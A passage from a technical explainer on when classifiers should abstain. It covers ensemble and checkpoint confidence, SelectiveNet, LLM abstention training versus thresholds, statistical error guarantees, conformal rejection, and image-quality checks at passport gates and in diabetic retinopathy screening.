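| Ensemble of ten | 10 | 10 | 84.7% | 88.7% |
| Checkpoints | 1 | One per checkpoint | 84.6% | 89.3% |
| Ensemble and checkpoints | 10 | Ten per checkpoint | 85.0% | 89.7% |

Checkpoints did about as well as the ensemble with a tenth of the training. Ten checkpoints were enough at high coverage, and 25 to 50 gave a good trade-off over the whole range. But each one has to be stored and run, which could be too slow for a gate that must compare two faces within a second.

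The signal weakens if training converges until the late checkpoints are nearly identical. It can also be misleading if the training data changed during training, because early checkpoints then reflect a different task. *Selective Prediction via Training Dynamics* (2022), an earlier account of the method, notes that a network may classify an input correctly even though its intermediate answers never settled. The system would abstain on such an input unnecessarily. Because *s* is not a probability, it cannot be used in Chow's rule until someone has measured how often the classifier errs at each score.

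### Learning when to abstain

Another approach is to train the abstention rule together with the classifier. SelectiveNet, which Geifman and El-Yaniv published in 2019, adds two outputs to an ordinary network. The main output predicts the class, a selector gives a number between 0 and 1 for whether to accept that prediction, and an auxiliary output classifies every input. Training minimises a combined loss:

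α × [average loss on accepted inputs + λ × (shortfall in coverage)²] + (1 − α) × [average loss on all inputs]

Here α balances the two parts, and λ sets the weight of the penalty, which applies only if the selector accepts less than the target share of inputs. Without this penalty, the selector could reduce the loss by accepting almost nothing. The auxiliary output keeps the network learning from the inputs that the selector rejects.

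SelectiveNet needs only one run per decision, but developers must change the network and train it for a chosen coverage. They cannot add the selector to a finished model as they could an ensemble score. A selector can also learn poorly if the classifier fits its training data almost perfectly, because that leaves few mistakes to learn from.

In *Towards Better Selective Classification* (2023), Leo Feng and colleagues concluded that SelectiveNet and similar methods did well mainly because their training produced a better classifier. Ranking inputs by that classifier's highest softmax probability worked better than using the learned selector. Rabanser followed this advice when testing self-adaptive training, which adds an "abstain" class to the network, and kept the network but ignored that class when ranking inputs.

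Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, found much the same in language models. Developers can train a language model to decline questions, or they can let it answer everything and withhold answers with low confidence scores. To compare the two approaches, Zhang and colleagues had both answer the same share of questions, *c*, and split the error rate into parts:

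error rate = *r*₀/*c* − *G*ₐₙₛ − ((1 − *c*)/*c*) × *G*_dis

*r*₀ is the starting model's error rate on all questions. *G*ₐₙₛ is the net number of answers that training corrected, divided by the number of questions answered. *G*_dis is the share of abstentions that were on questions the starting model got wrong.

Training a model to abstain can make it appear better at abstaining when it has only become better at answering. Suppose a model gets 400 of 1,000 questions wrong. A confidence threshold withholds 300 of its answers, 250 of them wrong, which leaves 150 errors among 700 answers, or 21.4%. After training to abstain, the same model also declines 300 questions, including 250 that it originally got wrong, but the training has corrected a net 35 of its other answers. That leaves 115 errors among 700 answers, or 16.4%.

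A training method called TruthRL rewards correct answers, penalises wrong ones and gives abstentions a score in between. Across three models and three sets of factual questions, 84.3% of its abstentions fell on questions the starting model got wrong, compared with 84.6% for a threshold on semantic entropy, which measures how much the meaning of a model's answers varies when it answers the same question several times. TruthRL's advantage came from its answers, with an average *G*ₐₙₛ of about 5 percentage points.

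Zhang and colleagues then trained the models only to answer correctly and added a confidence threshold afterwards. The best confidence score came from a small classifier that used the model's internal activations to predict whether an answer was right. At equal coverage, its average error rate was 1.5 percentage points below TruthRL's, with a 5-point improvement on one model and slightly worse results on the other two. The threshold's clearer advantage is that a designer can move it at any time to control coverage, whereas changing TruthRL's reward for abstaining and retraining shifted coverage by less than 5 points in eight of nine settings.

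Training for accuracy weakened some of the models' own confidence signals. Refitting the small classifier after training largely avoided the problem, so developers should recheck the confidence score whenever they update the model.

### From a score to a guarantee

A good score ranks inputs but does not promise an error rate. For that, the designer needs held-out data, meaning labelled cases that played no part in training. Geifman and El-Yaniv described a standard procedure in 2017, in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*:

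1. Rank the held-out cases by confidence and try a threshold in the middle.
2. Count the cases above the threshold and the errors among them.
3. Calculate the highest true error rate that is still reasonably consistent with those counts.
4. If this upper bound is below the target, lower the threshold to decide more cases. Otherwise, raise it.
5. Repeat, halving the range of possible thresholds each time, and keep a threshold whose bound meets the target.

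Suppose the classifier makes 10 errors on 2,000 decided cases. The observed error rate is 0.5%, but it could be low by chance. If the true rate were 0.85%, there would still be a 5% chance of seeing 10 errors or fewer, so 0.85% is the 95% upper bound. A designer who tested only this threshold could therefore claim with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1%. Testing several thresholds makes it more likely that one will look safe by chance, so Geifman and El-Yaniv divide the permitted 5% among the steps of the search.

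The guarantee therefore means that in at least 95% of possible held-out samples, the procedure chooses a threshold whose error rate on future decided cases is no more than 1%. That error rate is an average over all decided inputs from the same source as the sample, so the rate may be higher for older passport photographs or for patients with a rare condition. The guarantee also does not bound coverage.

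### The conformal version

Conformal prediction provides a guarantee in a different way. It produces a set of plausible classes for each input, and *Classification with Reject Option* turns these sets into an abstention rule for two classes. The method measures how strange an example looks compared with earlier examples whose classes are known. It tries each class in turn for the new input, and the class's p-value is the share of examples at least as strange as the new input with that class. The set contains every class whose p-value exceeds a chosen level ε.

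Suppose ε is 5% and a scan has the following p-values:

| p-value for "healthy" | p-value for "ill" | Classes in the set | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 2% | Healthy | Decide "healthy" |
| 40% | 12% | Both | Abstain, because the scan is ambiguous |
| 3% | 2% | Neither | Abstain, because the scan is unlike either class |

The sets miss the true class in a share ε of all cases. The error rate among the decided cases is different, because a set with both classes is never wrong and an empty set always is. The errors that remain fall on the sets with exactly one class:

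error rate on decided cases = (ε − share of empty sets) / share of sets with one class

If 2% of the prediction sets are empty and 70% contain one class, the error rate among the single-class sets is (5% − 2%)/70%, or 4.3%. If none are empty and only half contain one class, the error rate is 10%, even though the 95% guarantee still holds. *Classification with Reject Option* reports that earlier work used inconsistent or incorrect formulas for this rate.

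The formula is exact only if the system receives the true class after each prediction, adds the labelled case to its examples, and breaks ties between equally strange examples at random. A border gate usually gets no feedback on whether its decisions were right. If the designer instead fixes the examples in advance, the guarantee needs a second probability, like Geifman and El-Yaniv's, to account for the chance that those examples are unrepresentative.

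Both versions require the examples to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of the old and new cases is equally likely. They do not require a good classifier, but a poor one produces fewer sets with exactly one class. In a test on data about chemicals, a very simple method decided at most about 40% of cases, whatever the value of ε.

### The sample-size problem

Very low error rates need very large tests. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the bound is roughly

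*p* = 3/*n*

A test with no errors in 300 trials shows only that the error rate is probably below 1%. Showing that it is probably below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials with no errors. If even one error occurs, more trials are needed.

| Errors in the test | 95% upper bound | Trials needed to support 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/*n* | 30,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/*n* | 47,000 |
| 2 | 6.3/*n* | 63,000 |
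| 5 | 10.5/*n* | 105,000 |

A good system can easily fail the smallest test, which allows no errors in 30,000 trials. If its true error rate is 1 in 20,000, half the limit, it has only a 22% chance of passing. Its chance rises to 57% in a test that allows up to five errors in 105,000 trials. The tester has to choose the size of the test beforehand, because extending it until the result looks good would invalidate the bound.

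Abstention makes the test even larger, because only decided cases count towards *n*. A classifier with 50% coverage needs about 60,000 inputs to produce 30,000 decisions. If the designer also uses the data to choose among 16 thresholds, dividing the 5% among them raises the bound from 3/*n* to about 5.8/*n*, so the test needs 58,000 decisions. Choosing the threshold on one set of data and testing it once on another often requires fewer cases.

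When a limit applies to one class, *n* counts only trials from that class. To show that a screening test misses fewer than 1 in 10,000 ill patients, a clinic would need to test about 30,000 ill patients.

Biometric testers can collect comparisons quickly by pairing every volunteer with every other, but the resulting pairs are not independent. About 250 people yield more than 31,000 pairs, which seems to meet Frontex's recommended minimum of 30,000 comparisons between different travellers, but each person appears in 249 of them. One unusually common-looking face can therefore cause many false matches, and a sample that happens to include no such face can make the gate look more secure than it is. The 3/*n* rule would then give a bound that is too low.

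### When conditions change

These guarantees cover only inputs from the same source as the held-out data. A change in the mix of cases alone can break them. Suppose a screening system makes errors on 0.5% of its decisions with an old scanner and 6% with a new one. If the new scanner accounted for 5% of the decisions in the test, the overall error rate was 0.8%, within a limit of 1%. Once the new scanner accounts for half the decisions, the overall rate is 3.3%, even though the error rate on each scanner has not changed.

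Confidence scores can also fail on unfamiliar inputs. For example, a classifier might take one measurement, *x*, and have a gap of 2*x* between its two logits. If its training data lie between −2 and 2, its confidence is 88% at *x* = 1 and 99.995% at *x* = 5, where it has no data. Softmax confidence keeps rising with distance from the border between the classes, so it can miss novel inputs such as the sunlit face at the passport gate.

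Rabanser and Papernot observed the effect with blurred and otherwise corrupted photographs, and with cancer images from a hospital whose data was not used in training. As the corruption of the photographs became more severe, accuracy at a given coverage fell further below what a perfect ranking would achieve, and abstaining no longer separated easy cases from hard ones. They recommend combining abstention with a check for changes in the data, or with training that makes the ranking more robust. Attackers can also craft inputs that receive high confidence.

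### Abstaining for lack of data

Franc and Paplham (2025), in *Epistemic Reject Option Prediction*, propose a rule that abstains when the training data are insufficient. It compares the classifier with an ideal one that knows the true probabilities. The expected extra loss from using the real classifier is called the regret, and the system abstains if the regret for an input exceeds a chosen limit. The total expected loss then has two parts:

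total = unavoidable loss + regret

The method estimates the regret using many models that fit the training data, each weighted by its plausibility. When every error has a loss of 1, the regret is the average of the models' highest probabilities minus the highest probability in their averaged prediction. A system that has only the averaged prediction cannot distinguish the following invented cases.

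| Case | Probability of "same person" in the plausible models | Average | Total chance of error | Unavoidable | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical twin | All 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Sunlit face | Half 95%, half 5% | 50% | 50% | 5% | 45% |

The regret rule abstains on the sunlit face but classifies the twin, because even the ideal classifier would be wrong about the twin half the time, which keeps the regret low. Regret alone is therefore a poor safety rule. A gate should abstain in both cases, and the regret can then indicate whether to collect more training data, as for the sunlit face, or ask for different evidence, as for the twin.

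Franc and Paplham prove that, under Bayesian assumptions, their rule minimises expected regret plus the penalty for abstaining. The designer must state in advance how plausible each model is, the family of models must include the true one, and the training examples must be independent draws from the true distribution. The assumption that the family includes the true model is especially hard to justify for unfamiliar inputs. A family can fit faces in indoor light very well but contain no model that accurately describes faces in low sun, and then the estimated regret may be wrong too.

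The rule was tested only on simulated data, in a task that required predicting a number from a curve. The data followed the kind of model the method assumes, and the regret had an exact formula. Over 3,000 trials at each training size, the new rule gave the lowest regret. With little data, abstaining based on the total expected loss worked almost as well. Nobody can calculate the regret exactly for neural networks, so developers would have to approximate it with an ensemble or dropout.

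In *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026) tested how well 14 such approximations work on real images. Several people had labelled each image, and the spread of their labels served as an estimate of the true probabilities. One collection had about 50 labels for each of 10,000 photographs. The methods that best identified regret there differed from those that best detected unfamiliar images. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.18 for images that resembled the training data and 0.04 for very different ones, where 1 would mean identical rankings. On photographs of faces labelled by apparent age, the correlations were higher, at 0.64 and 0.47.

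Detecting unfamiliar inputs is a different task from detecting ordinary errors, because an unfamiliar input is not always difficult to classify. A sunlit face, for example, could be rare in the training data and still easy to match. A detector of unfamiliar inputs should therefore compare how common an input is among outside images with how common it is in the training data, whatever the classifier does with it. Designers have to test this ability directly, since a detector that catches ordinary errors well may still miss unfamiliar inputs.

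Current methods also do poorly at separating regret from unavoidable loss. Paplhám and colleagues prove that a designer who limits both the error rate and the regret should rank inputs by a weighted sum of regret and unavoidable loss. In two image collections where these two quantities differed clearly, combining a method's separate estimates of them came only 4% and 9% closer to the best possible result than using the method's better single score.

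## Turning away poor-quality samples before classification

The confidence signals described so far come from a classifier that has already processed the input. Many biometric and medical systems also check the sample beforehand. If an image is too dark, too blurred or partly covered, the system requests another and makes no decision. The check takes little computation, and the user can often fix the problem on the spot. However, it measures image quality, which is only loosely related to the chance of a wrong decision.

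### From capture to comparison

At the imagined passport gate, a picture would go through these steps:

1. The camera captures the traveller's face.
2. A quality algorithm gives the picture a score, often a whole number from 0 to 100, with higher scores for better pictures.
3. If the score is below a quality threshold, the screen asks the traveller to look again. The gate makes no comparison, so the attempt is a failure to acquire.
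4. If the score reaches the threshold, the gate compares the picture with the passport photograph and decides as before.

Schlett, Rathgeb and colleagues (2023) explain in *Considerations on the Evaluation of Biometric Quality Assessment Algorithms* that "quality" in biometrics means usefulness for recognition. A sharp photo that misses the traveller's face should therefore score low. Some algorithms combine measures of visible defects. VeriEye, a commercial iris recognition product, scores focus, contrast at the pupil's edge, how much of the iris the eyelids and lashes cover, and whether the eye is looking at the camera. Other algorithms learn from recognition results. *Visible Iris Area as a Quality Metric for Reliable Iris Recognition* (2025) fits a model that predicts whether comparisons with a given image will be correct. Of the three eye measurements tested in the paper, visible iris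 area gave the lowest error rates.

A quality algorithm evaluates only one of the two pictures in a comparison. It cannot detect the kind of ambiguity that identical twins cause, because the photographs of both twins may be excellent.

A quality check can let a poor sample through, or it can turn away a good one and annoy the user needlessly. *Predictive Quality Assessment for Mobile Secure Graphics* (2025) measures both errors for phone pictures of security graphics. Suppose 1,000 genuine travellers use a passport gate, and 40 of them would fail to match their own passports. If the quality check turns away 50 pictures, including 21 of those 40, the gate wrongly denies 19 of the remaining 950 travellers, or 2% instead of 4%. But 29 travellers have to be photographed again although their first picture would have matched.

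A quality threshold that works in one place may not work in another. Schlett and colleagues converted the raw scores of five face quality algorithms to a 0–100 scale. One method gave each whole number an equal share of the pictures. When they set up this scale with pictures from the same collection as the test pictures, the error curves differed from those for the raw scores by 2% to 3% on average, compared with about 25% when they used a different collection. An airport that copies a threshold of 40 from another airport may therefore turn away far more or far fewer travellers than it expects.

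### The error-versus-discard curve

Testers evaluate a quality score by discarding the samples with the lowest scores and measuring how much the error rate falls. Grother and Tabassi introduced this test in 2007 and called it the "error versus reject characteristic". The ISO/IEC standard on sample quality has since replaced "reject" with "discard" because "reject" has other meanings in biometrics.

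The usual version concerns false non-matches, and a tester draws it as follows:

1. Collect many pairs of pictures in which both pictures show the same person.
2. Compare each pair, using one recognition system and one fixed comparison threshold. The share of pairs that fail to match is the starting error.
3. Give each pair the quality score of its worse picture.
4. Discard the pairs with the lowest score and recalculate the error rate among those that remain.
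5. Repeat with the next-lowest score, and plot the error rate against the share of pairs discarded.

Here is an invented example with 1,000 pairs, 50 of which fail to match.

| Pairs discarded | Pairs left | False non-matches left | FNMR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 50 | 5.0% |
| 50 | 950 | 30 | 3.2% |
| 100 | 900 | 20 | 2.2% |
| 200 | 800 | 14 | 1.8% |
| 500 | 500 | 5 | 1.0% |
| 980 | 20 | 1 | 5.0% |
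| 990 | 10 | 1 | 10.0% |

Most of the benefit comes early, since the first 100 discards remove 30 errors and the next 100 only 6. Near the end, the error rate rises sharply. One false non-match remains, perhaps between two excellent photographs taken 20 years apart, and it makes up a growing share of the few pairs left. If the tester discarded that pair next, the rate would drop to zero. Schlett and colleagues observed this kind of "explosion" with real face data. The right-hand end of the curve therefore depends on a handful of pairs and is weak evidence of how well the quality algorithm works.

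Two reference lines help in reading the rest of the curve. A quality score assigned at random would leave the error rate at about 5% throughout, so a curve above that level means the score does worse than random. A perfect score would discard only failing pairs. Testers usually approximate its curve with a straight line that falls one percentage point for every 1% of pairs discarded. The true optimum is slightly higher because the number of remaining pairs also shrinks.

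The gap between the straight line and the best achievable result matters when the starting error is large. *AFID* (2026) presents software for identifying fingermarks, the often smudged prints that people leave on surfaces. On one collection, the software's first suggestion was wrong for 32.4% of the marks. Discarding the 20% with the worst quality scores lowered this to 22.0%. A perfect quality score would have lowered it to 15.5%, not the 12.4% given by the straight line, so the actual score achieved 61% of the possible improvement.

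The curve's horizontal axis is easy to misread because it usually shows the percentage of pairs discarded, not the percentage of pictures. Testers discard a pair if either picture is poor. If they discard 10% of the pictures and every picture appears in equally many pairs, they lose up to about 19% of the pairs. A passport gate checks only the live picture, so a point marked 19% on the curve may correspond to turning away 10% of the travellers.

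Only the left-hand part of the curve, where few samples are discarded, reflects how an operator would run a system. Schlett and colleagues advise against considering discard rates above about 30%, and remark that nobody would consider a system successful if it discarded 20% of its samples. The iris study of visible area considered discard rates only up to 7%.

The part of the curve that matters most is unreliable for choosing between products. Researchers often rank quality algorithms by the area under the curve up to some limit. Schlett and colleagues ranked five algorithms in 200 ways, with limits from 1% to 20% and starting errors from 1% to 10%. On one set of small, blurry faces, the same algorithm came first under some settings and last under others. The rankings varied most when the limit was low, so a vendor could pick the settings that make its product look best. Schlett and colleagues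 recommend using the higher limits within the realistic range.

### Good pictures of the wrong person

Curves like these usually cover only pairs from the same person. They leave open whether a quality check also prevents false matches.

Venkataswamy, Imtiaz and Schuckers (2025), in *Nine Years of Pediatric Iris Recognition*, followed 276 children in Potsdam, New York, who joined between the ages of 4 and 12. They photographed the children's eyes about twice a year, with a break during the pandemic, and collected 18,318 usable images. They compared each child's first images with later ones using two programs, VeriEye and the open-source OpenIris. They also made 138,190 comparisons between different children. With thresholds adjusted for children, the overall false non-match rate was 0.16% for VeriEye and 0.29% for OpenIris, at a false match rate of about 0.1%.

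Poor quality was closely associated with false non-matches. Of the 164 same-child pairs that at least one program failed to match, about 128 included an image with a quality score below 45. A threshold of 45 therefore looks useful, although Venkataswamy and colleagues don't say how many successful comparisons it would also have blocked. Quality scores did not predict every failure. In 29 pairs that only OpenIris failed to match, the program could not trace the edge of the pupil, even though the images had an average score of 60.

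Venkataswamy and colleagues found no significant correlation between false matches and image quality. VeriEye produced 85 false matches and OpenIris 97. Only three pairs of children were falsely matched by both programs, and the worse images in those pairs scored 45, 49 and 65 for quality. Rejecting every image that scored below 45 would have let all three pairs through. The researchers conclude that screening by quality cannot prevent false matches. Requiring both programs to agree would have worked better, removing all but those three.

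A plausible reason for the difference is that blur or a drooping eyelid hides detail that two pictures of the same eye would otherwise share, which lowers their comparison score. Pictures of two different eyes share little detail to begin with, so their score has little room to fall.

The evidence is weaker than one would expect from a study of this size. Across all 138,190 comparisons, a correlation of 0.01 would be statistically significant, but Venkataswamy and colleagues report that correlations of up to 0.06 were not significant. Their test therefore probably covered only the false matches. If so, it could not show whether poor images cause false matches more often than good ones do. They also removed the 97 worst images by hand before the analysis, so the results provide no evidence about very poor images.

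The evidence from face recognition is mixed. *Automatic Face Image Quality Prediction* (2017) tested three face recognition programs and found that removing poor images lowered the false non-match rate for all three but did not clearly improve the false match rate. For one program, removing the quarter of images that people had rated worst raised the false match rate slightly. *Accuracy and Fairness of Facial Recognition Technology in Low-Quality Police Images* (2025), an experiment with computer-generated faces, found the most false matches among images close to their original high quality, though low contrast and excessive brightness could also cause many.

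Some image defects can cause a face recognition system to match pictures of different people. *Lights, Camera, Matching* (2025) reports a higher false match rate (FMR) when both pictures are underexposed or both are overexposed. *Harnessing Unrecognizable Faces for Improving Face Recognition* (2021) offers an explanation. A face recognition network turns each picture into a list of numbers, with similar numbers for pictures of the same person. In that study, faces too degraded to recognise also received similar numbers, even when they belonged to different people, so a system could wrongly match them.

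A quality check can prevent some false matches when both pictures might share a serious defect. This could happen at a bank that compares a dim selfie with another dim selfie taken when the customer opened the account. It is less likely at a passport gate, where the photograph on the chip should be reasonably good. An impostor can also get past the quality check by standing still and looking into the camera. Suppose 1,000 impostors try the gate from the earlier example, which has an FMR of 1%, and the quality check turns away 50 of them. If quality has no effect on false matches, the gate lets in 9 or 10 of the other 950, compared with 10 without the check. That difference disappears once the 50 have tried again with better pictures.

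By itself, then, such a check may reduce denials of genuine users without stopping impostors. But if fewer genuine users fail to match, the operator can improve security by setting a stricter comparison threshold, which would bring the FNMR back to its old level and lower the FMR. Schlett and colleagues describe a suitable version of the curve that holds the FMR fixed and plots the change in FNMR, showing how much of the benefit remains at the same level of security.

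### Refused photographs in Thai clinics

In medical screening, the quality check has a different risk, because the person it turns away may be ill. Diabetic retinopathy is retinal damage caused by diabetes. It can lead to blindness, but doctors can usually prevent this if they find the damage in time. Screening programmes photograph the back of the eye, and several companies sell software that grades the pictures.

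Google tested such software in Thailand between 2018 and 2020. According to MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab*, the country had about 4.5 million people with diabetes and only 200 retinal specialists. Nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the pictures to a specialist elsewhere, and the results could take ten weeks. The software could grade a picture within ten minutes, but Google had designed it to refuse pictures below a quality threshold to keep its accuracy high.

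Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, observed and interviewed nurses at 11 clinics. They found that clinics with few resources had trouble producing images that met the software's image-quality threshold. Nurses were screening dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and the software rejected more than a fifth of the images. A 2026 review in *Retinal Physician* puts the rejection rate at 8% to 39%.

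Patients whose pictures failed the check had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was a burden for anyone who had no car or could not take time off work. Some nurses spent time retaking or editing pictures. They were especially frustrated when they saw no sign of disease in a rejected picture and thought the extra appointment was unnecessary.

Refusals on this scale could overwhelm the specialists the software was supposed to relieve. The health ministry wanted to screen 2.7 million people a year, 60% of those with diabetes. If one in five needed to see a specialist because of a bad picture, that would add 540,000 appointments a year, or 2,700 for each specialist, not counting treatment for the cases the software found.

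*Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) measured the software's accuracy at nine Thai primary care sites. The software detected 91.4% of sight-threatening cases, compared with 84.8% for the specialists who checked the same images, so it was good at grading the images it accepted. Of the 7,651 patients, 31.5% were referred, a figure that combines referrals for disease, poor vision and unusable images. The clinics' difficulties came largely from rejected images and slow internet connections.

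Google's team considered training nurses to use their own judgement in borderline cases and adapting the software to handle imperfect images. Clinics can also improve image quality. Duggal, Chauhan and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings*, set up dark rooms at two Indian health centres, where patients sat for at least two minutes to widen their pupils without eye drops.

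Their trial had the opposite problem from the Thai one, since the software accepted almost everything. Human graders judged 50 of 686 eyes impossible to grade from the pictures, but the software turned away only 4 of those and gave results for the other 46. Of the 50 eyes, 21 had a cataract, a clouding of the lens that also needs an eye doctor's attention. An unusable picture can be a sign of a problem with the eye, and software that grades it anyway may hide that sign.

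### Refusing pictures or lowering the threshold

Poschkamp, Kantz and colleagues (2025), in *Customizing AI‐based screening with real‐world data*, compared two products that handle poor pictures in different ways. The study included 1,716 patients at a diabetes centre in north-eastern Germany. An ophthalmologist examined every patient after widening the pupils with drops, and this examination served as the reference standard. The ophthalmologist found more than mild disease, the usual criterion for referral, in 313 patients, 134 of whom had severe disease.

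Staff took the photographs without eye drops, which is quicker and more comfortable but gives worse pictures. They could not get any picture at all from 98 patients. The two products treated the rest as follows:

- IDx-DR needs four pictures, two of each eye. If they are incomplete or too poor, it gives no result. Another 35 patients had incomplete sets, and IDx-DR refused the pictures of 438 more (25.5% of all patients). That left 1,145 patients with a result.
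- RetCAD gives every available picture a disease score from 0 to 5, as well as a quality score. It marks very poor pictures and suggests a referral, but still reports the disease score. All 1,618 patients with a picture therefore had a result.

Poschkamp and colleagues calculated what would happen if everyone who had no result or whose result indicated more than mild disease went to an ophthalmologist. They used RetCAD's standard threshold for more than mild disease, a score of 2, and also tried thresholds of about 1 and 0.1. The breakdown below follows from their published rates and totals.

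| | IDx-DR | RetCAD, threshold 2 | RetCAD, threshold 1.02 | RetCAD, threshold 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Referred without a result | 571 | 98 | 98 | 98 |
| Referred, disease correctly found | 165 | 188 | 232 | 250 |
| Referred, false alarm | 164 | 83 | 234 | 418 |
| **All referrals** | **900** | **369** | **564** | **766** |
| More than mild disease missed | 18 | 79 | 35 | 17 |
| Severe disease missed | 2 | 13 | 8 | 2 |

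With its standard threshold, RetCAD needed far fewer examinations than IDx-DR but missed 13 severe cases instead of 2. At its lowest threshold, it also missed only 2 and sent 134 fewer patients to a doctor than IDx-DR did. On these figures, grading every image at the lowest threshold worked better than rejecting poor-quality images.

This is possible because the programme sends patients to an ophthalmologist whether the classifier refuses their picture or detects disease. At a passport gate, by contrast, a denial and a request for another look have different consequences. Since patients in this programme either have an examination or go home, the best choice depends only on how likely they are to be ill. If missing a case does as much harm as 20 unnecessary examinations, the programme should refer anyone whose chance of disease is above about 5%.

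If a picture is useless, the patient's chance of having more than mild disease stays at about the average for similar patients. Of the 473 patients whose pictures IDx-DR could not use, 84 (18%) had more than mild disease. That is well above 5%, so referring all of them would be right if the pictures were all useless. But RetCAD evidently got useful information from many of them. A blurred picture may still show obvious bleeding, or enough healthy retina to make disease unlikely. By rejecting these pictures, IDx-DR lost that information and had to handle all 473 patients the same way.

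According to the published rates, 46 of the 98 patients without any picture (47%) had more than mild disease, and 29 had severe disease. Perhaps eyes that diabetes has already damaged are harder to photograph. Only 18% of the patients with unusable pictures had more than mild disease, close to the 16% among those whom IDx-DR could analyse. So an unusable picture indicated little about a patient's health, but having no picture at all was a strong warning sign. With both products, a doctor needs to see the patients without pictures, whatever the threshold.

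Lowering the threshold had diminishing returns. Lowering it from 2 to 1.02 added 195 examinations and found 44 more patients with disease, or about one for every four examinations. Lowering it from 1.02 to 0.1 added 202 examinations and found only 18 more, or about one for every eleven. The last step caught six severe cases, or about one for every 34 examinations, but a clinic with few ophthalmologists might reasonably stop earlier.

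The advantage over IDx-DR may not be as large elsewhere, mainly because Poschkamp and colleagues chose the lower thresholds using the same patients on whom they measured the results. Some of the apparent improvement may therefore be luck. The difference between 13 and 2 severe cases is also based on few patients.

The threshold of 0.1 could be especially sensitive to local conditions because about two-thirds of all the eyes scored between 0 and 0.1. If a different camera raised every score slightly, the number of false alarms could rise sharply. Poschkamp and colleagues warn that the best threshold may differ in other populations.

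The comparison also involves two different products, so it can't isolate the effect of refusing pictures. RetCAD may be better at grading poor images. A cleaner experiment would run one program twice, once with refusals and once without. Some of the data for this exists, since RetCAD marked at least one eye as too poor in 120 patients, but the referral totals don't take those marks into account. Referring all the marked patients would have raised the number of referrals from 369 to at most 489. Poschkamp and colleagues do not report how many of the 79 missed cases this would have caught.

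IDx-DR was about as strict as an ophthalmologist who graded the same photographs. The ophthalmologist could not grade 499 patients, including 98 who had no photographs, and IDx-DR could not grade 571. Among the patients they could grade, the ophthalmologist missed 42 cases of more than mild disease, 4 of them severe. Some disease evidently does not show in photographs taken through a narrow pupil. RetCAD's quality check was much more lenient. Photographs that an ophthalmologist rated uninterpretable had an average quality score of 32, above RetCAD's cut-off of 25.

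### Counting the patients without a result

The share of ill patients that a test detects is called its sensitivity. For a system that may refuse pictures, this figure depends heavily on which patients the researchers count. IDx-DR detected 165 of the 183 ill patients it analysed, a sensitivity of 90.2%. But it gave no result for another 130 ill patients. It therefore detected 165 of all 313, or 52.7%. The two figures are related by

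sensitivity over everyone = sensitivity on analysed patients × share of ill patients analysed

For IDx-DR, that is 90.2% × 58.5%. The second factor is coverage among ill patients, which can be lower than the overall coverage usually reported. IDx-DR analysed 66.7% of all patients but only 58.5% of the ill ones.

Neither figure measures how many ill patients would reach a doctor, because the programme is supposed to refer everyone without a result. If all of them attended, 295 of the 313 (94.2%) would be examined. Which product looks better depends on which of these three ways of counting is used.

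| Sensitivity for more than mild disease | IDx-DR | RetCAD, threshold 2 | RetCAD, threshold 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Among patients with a result | 90.2% | 70.4% | 93.6% |
| Among everyone, if no result counts as a miss | 52.7% | 60.1% | 79.9% |
| Among everyone, if all patients without a result see a doctor | 94.2% | 74.8% | 94.6% |

The first row compares different groups of patients, since RetCAD also graded the difficult images that IDx-DR rejected. The second row understates sensitivity for a clinic with a working referral system, and the third overstates it if referred patients don't attend. If only half of the 130 ill patients without an IDx-DR result attended, the sensitivity would be 73.5%, even if every patient with a positive result did.

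Many referred patients may not attend. In the Indian trial, Duggal and colleagues could confirm that only 9 of 64 referred patients had visited an ophthalmologist, though they reached only 28 by telephone, so the true number may be higher. The most common reason for not going was the harvest. Rahmati, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence improves follow-up appointment uptake for diabetic retinal assessment*, reviewed six studies and found that patients were more likely to attend when software had done the first grading, probably because they got the result at once. In a randomised trial in Rwanda, 51.5% attended within a month after grading by software, compared with 39.6% after grading by people, so almost half still did not attend even with software grading. Patients told only that their picture was unusable may feel even less urgency than those told they have signs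 of disease.

Studies that leave out ungradable pictures overstate what the software achieves in a clinic. Poschkamp and colleagues cite the trial behind IDx-DR's US approval, in which sensitivity was 87.2%, above the regulator's benchmark of 85%. But 73 of the 892 patients who completed the procedures had no full analysis. If those patients were ill as often as the others, and a missing result counted as a miss, sensitivity would have been about 80%. Sensitivity fell much less than in Germany because the software could analyse 92% of the patients.

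Other studies exclude difficult cases before the software analyses any images. Duggal and colleagues left out incomplete sets of images, and Raumviboonsuk and colleagues excluded anyone whose eyes the staff could not photograph. In the German clinic, nearly half of the patients without a photograph had disease that needed a doctor's attention, so excluding such patients can remove some of the people a screening programme most needs to find.

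## What repeated attempts do to error rates

A user whose picture fails the quality check, or whose score falls in the undecided band, usually tries again, and an impostor can do the same. Retries can make the error rates for the whole transaction differ from those for a single attempt, by an amount that depends on which results lead to a retry and whether a second attempt is likely to go better than the first.

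### From one attempt to a whole transaction

Suppose a gate permits *n* attempts and opens as soon as one of them matches. It turns a genuine user away only if every attempt fails, but it lets an impostor in if any attempt succeeds. If the attempts are independent, so that failing once does not change the odds of failing again, the rates for the transaction are

FRR = FNMRⁿ

FAR = 1 − (1 − FMR)ⁿ

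The second formula subtracts from 1 the chance that the impostor fails every time. While the FAR is small, it is close to *n* × FMR. With an FMR of 1 in 10,000 and an FNMR of 5%, the formulas give these results:

| Attempts permitted | FAR | FRR |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10,000 | 5% |
| 2 | 1 in 5,000 | 0.25% |
| 3 | 1 in 3,333 | 0.0125% |
| 5 | 1 in 2,000 | 0.00003% |
| 100 | 1 in 100 | Practically zero |

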